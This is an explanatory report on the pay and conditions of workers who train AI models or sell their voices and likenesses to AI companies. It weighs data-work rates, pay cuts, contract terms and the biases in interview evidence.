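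Journalists who are hired as general contributors sell a skill that many other people have. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes who else does the better-paid work: office professionals who have lost their jobs, people with full-time jobs who train AI in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. An unemployed screenwriter therefore competes with a lawyer who doesn't depend on the income. If AI displaces more office workers, more people will apply, which will tend to lower the hourly rate.

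Experts can charge more when a developer needs knowledge that few people have. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach AI their jobs, and calls the trade both a bonanza and bleak. Futurism (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, describes Mercor hiring job-seekers to train AI in the work they used to do. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 people who taught its chatbot, most of them generalists, and said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold.

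This shift is mixed news for creative workers. An experienced comedy writer or film editor is a specialist if a developer wants a model to write jokes or cut scenes. But the developer may need only a few dozen such people, and only until the model learns the skill. Most writers are more likely to be hired as generalists, for whom demand seems weaker.

### What an hourly rate is worth

Mercor advertised $45 an hour to Katya, the content writer. At that rate, a worker would earn $30,000 a year from 667 hours of work, or about 13 hours a week. That looks like a full-time income for a part-time job, if there is enough work. But Katya's first project stopped after two days. If every project did the same and provided 16 paid hours, each would pay $720, and a worker would need 42 projects a year to earn $30,000.

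Unpaid time between projects also lowers workers' real pay. If a worker spends six unpaid hours on applications, tests and training for every 16 hours paid at $45, the real rate is about $33 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American data workers, lists unpaid training, waiting for tasks and sudden loss of access to work among their main complaints. It also covers low wages and jobs with no advancement, but notes that workers value the flexibility.

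Pay can fall from one project to the next. In November 2025 Mercor reportedly ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people were working at $21 an hour, and offered many of them a similar one at $16, a cut of 24 percent. Workers had no time to look for something else, and Mercor knew that many would accept the lower rate. An individual contractor in that position has little bargaining power, like the voice artist who saw no point in haggling over $300.

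*Ghost Workers* and *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* are better evidence than individual stories because the researchers collected many accounts. For the second study, the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50, who worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all the interviewees wrote prompts for language models or judged the answers. Some received less pay for overtime.

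One report comes from a union that wants to organise data workers, and AlgorithmWatch campaigns against harmful uses of AI, so both had reason to look for bad conditions. Neither group studied creative workers in particular, and a successful novelist hired to judge fiction may be treated much better than someone who compares chatbot answers all day. Still, the complaints resemble Katya's closely enough to suggest that her experience wasn't unusual.

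### A new occupation or a series of short projects?

Freelance illustrators and session musicians, like data workers, have long moved from one short project to the next, and many have had careers of thirty years or more. For them, each job makes the next one easier to get. An illustrator's published covers attract other publishers, and a violinist who plays well at one session gets a call about another.

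Data workers have much less to help them get future work. They can rarely show anyone the answers they wrote for a chatbot, and their names don't appear on the finished product. A writer who has completed twenty projects may have a good rating on one platform, but that rating is worthless elsewhere, and the platform can close the account.

The industry as a whole looks more permanent than its individual projects. Mercor could not earn its large revenue without a steady flow of projects. Someone who learns quickly and is registered with several platforms may be able to move between them and earn a regular income. Bianet's evening workers may be best placed, because they lose only part of their income if a project ends suddenly. The same work is much riskier for a displaced writer who needs it to pay the rent.

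Data work is an occupation in the sense that many people do it and companies compete to recruit them, but it lacks most of what lets someone plan a life around a job. AlgorithmWatch cites a World Bank estimate that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers of all kinds in 2023. Nobody knows how many of them train AI, how many used to do creative work, or how long they stay.

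### People who sold a voice or a face

The sellers who sound happiest are mostly people who get paid each time someone uses their replica, such as Carroll and the ElevenLabs speakers Bogart and Patrick. Bogart's replica is also partly an advertisement, because it has brought in live recording work.

Owning a replica is closer to renting out a flat than to having an occupation. After the recording session, Carroll has little left to do, and the commission depends on app users and the companies that maintain the voices. This can be a good living, but while a landlord who loses a tenant can look for another, a voice owner can do little if the platform promotes newer voices. The owner could record a new style or language, but each new voice may compete with the old ones.

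People who regret a sale often learned too late what they had agreed to. Adam Coy, the New York actor who received $1,000, sold the use of his image for a year. AFP reported that his partner's mother later saw videos in which his avatar claimed to be from the future and predicted disasters. The same report described the South Korean actor Simon Lee, whose avatar appeared on social media as a surgeon and a gynaecologist promoting dubious cures. Lee said he would have accepted a decent advertisement, but his contract gave him no way to have the videos removed.

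Katell and colleagues report that Equity has heard from members who recorded for AI voice developers on the understanding that the recordings were for data and research. The members later learned that the developers had passed the rights to clients who used their voices commercially. They might have accepted the same deal at a higher price. They object that the buyer treated a training recording as a licence for a digital replica, which is usually worth much more.

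The contrast suggests that the terms of a sale matter at least as much as the decision to sell. Sellers who can see how often their voice replica is used, block certain uses and collect a payment each time have something like a continuing business. Those who give up control for a single fee get enough money for a month or two, but the risk lasts as long as the contract. Still, a performer with no other work may sensibly prefer $1,000 now to a share of sales that may never come.

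### Why interviews can't show what is typical

Journalists look for people with a story to tell, and companies that buy voices recommend their best-paid sellers for interviews. Suppose 1,000 people have sold their voices. Twenty of them live on the income, 30 have found their voices in embarrassing advertisements, and the other 950 received a small sum and rarely think about it. If a reporter interviews three people from each of the first two groups, the article may be accurate, but half the sellers in it will make a living from their voices, compared with 2 percent of all sellers.

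Payment totals can slightly correct the bias in first-hand accounts. The average payout at ElevenLabs shows that Carroll's income is exceptional, though her account may be entirely accurate. No comparable average exists for screenwriters who work for Mercor or actors who sell their faces, and confidentiality contracts may keep many of them from discussing their work. The least successful sellers are also the hardest to find, since actors whose faces nobody licensed have little reason to contact reporters.

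Surveys avoid some of these problems, but the published ones seem to omit the most important figure, the share of displaced workers' lost creative income that data sales replace. Calculating it requires knowing how much yearly income each person has lost to AI and how much they now get from data. Suppose a writer has lost $40,000 a year. One 16-hour project at $45 an hour would replace less than 2 percent of that, while working 15 hours a week for 40 weeks at the same rate would replace about two thirds.

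A writer who trains AI to supplement creative work and one who has left the trade would both tell an interviewer that they now train AI for $45 an hour. To distinguish them, researchers would have to ask about hours and annual earnings, and repeat the survey every year to see whether the income lasts. They would also have to find people who have left their trade and their union, probably through tax records or a general household survey. An estimate from union members alone would mostly describe people who still have some creative work and supplement it with data work.
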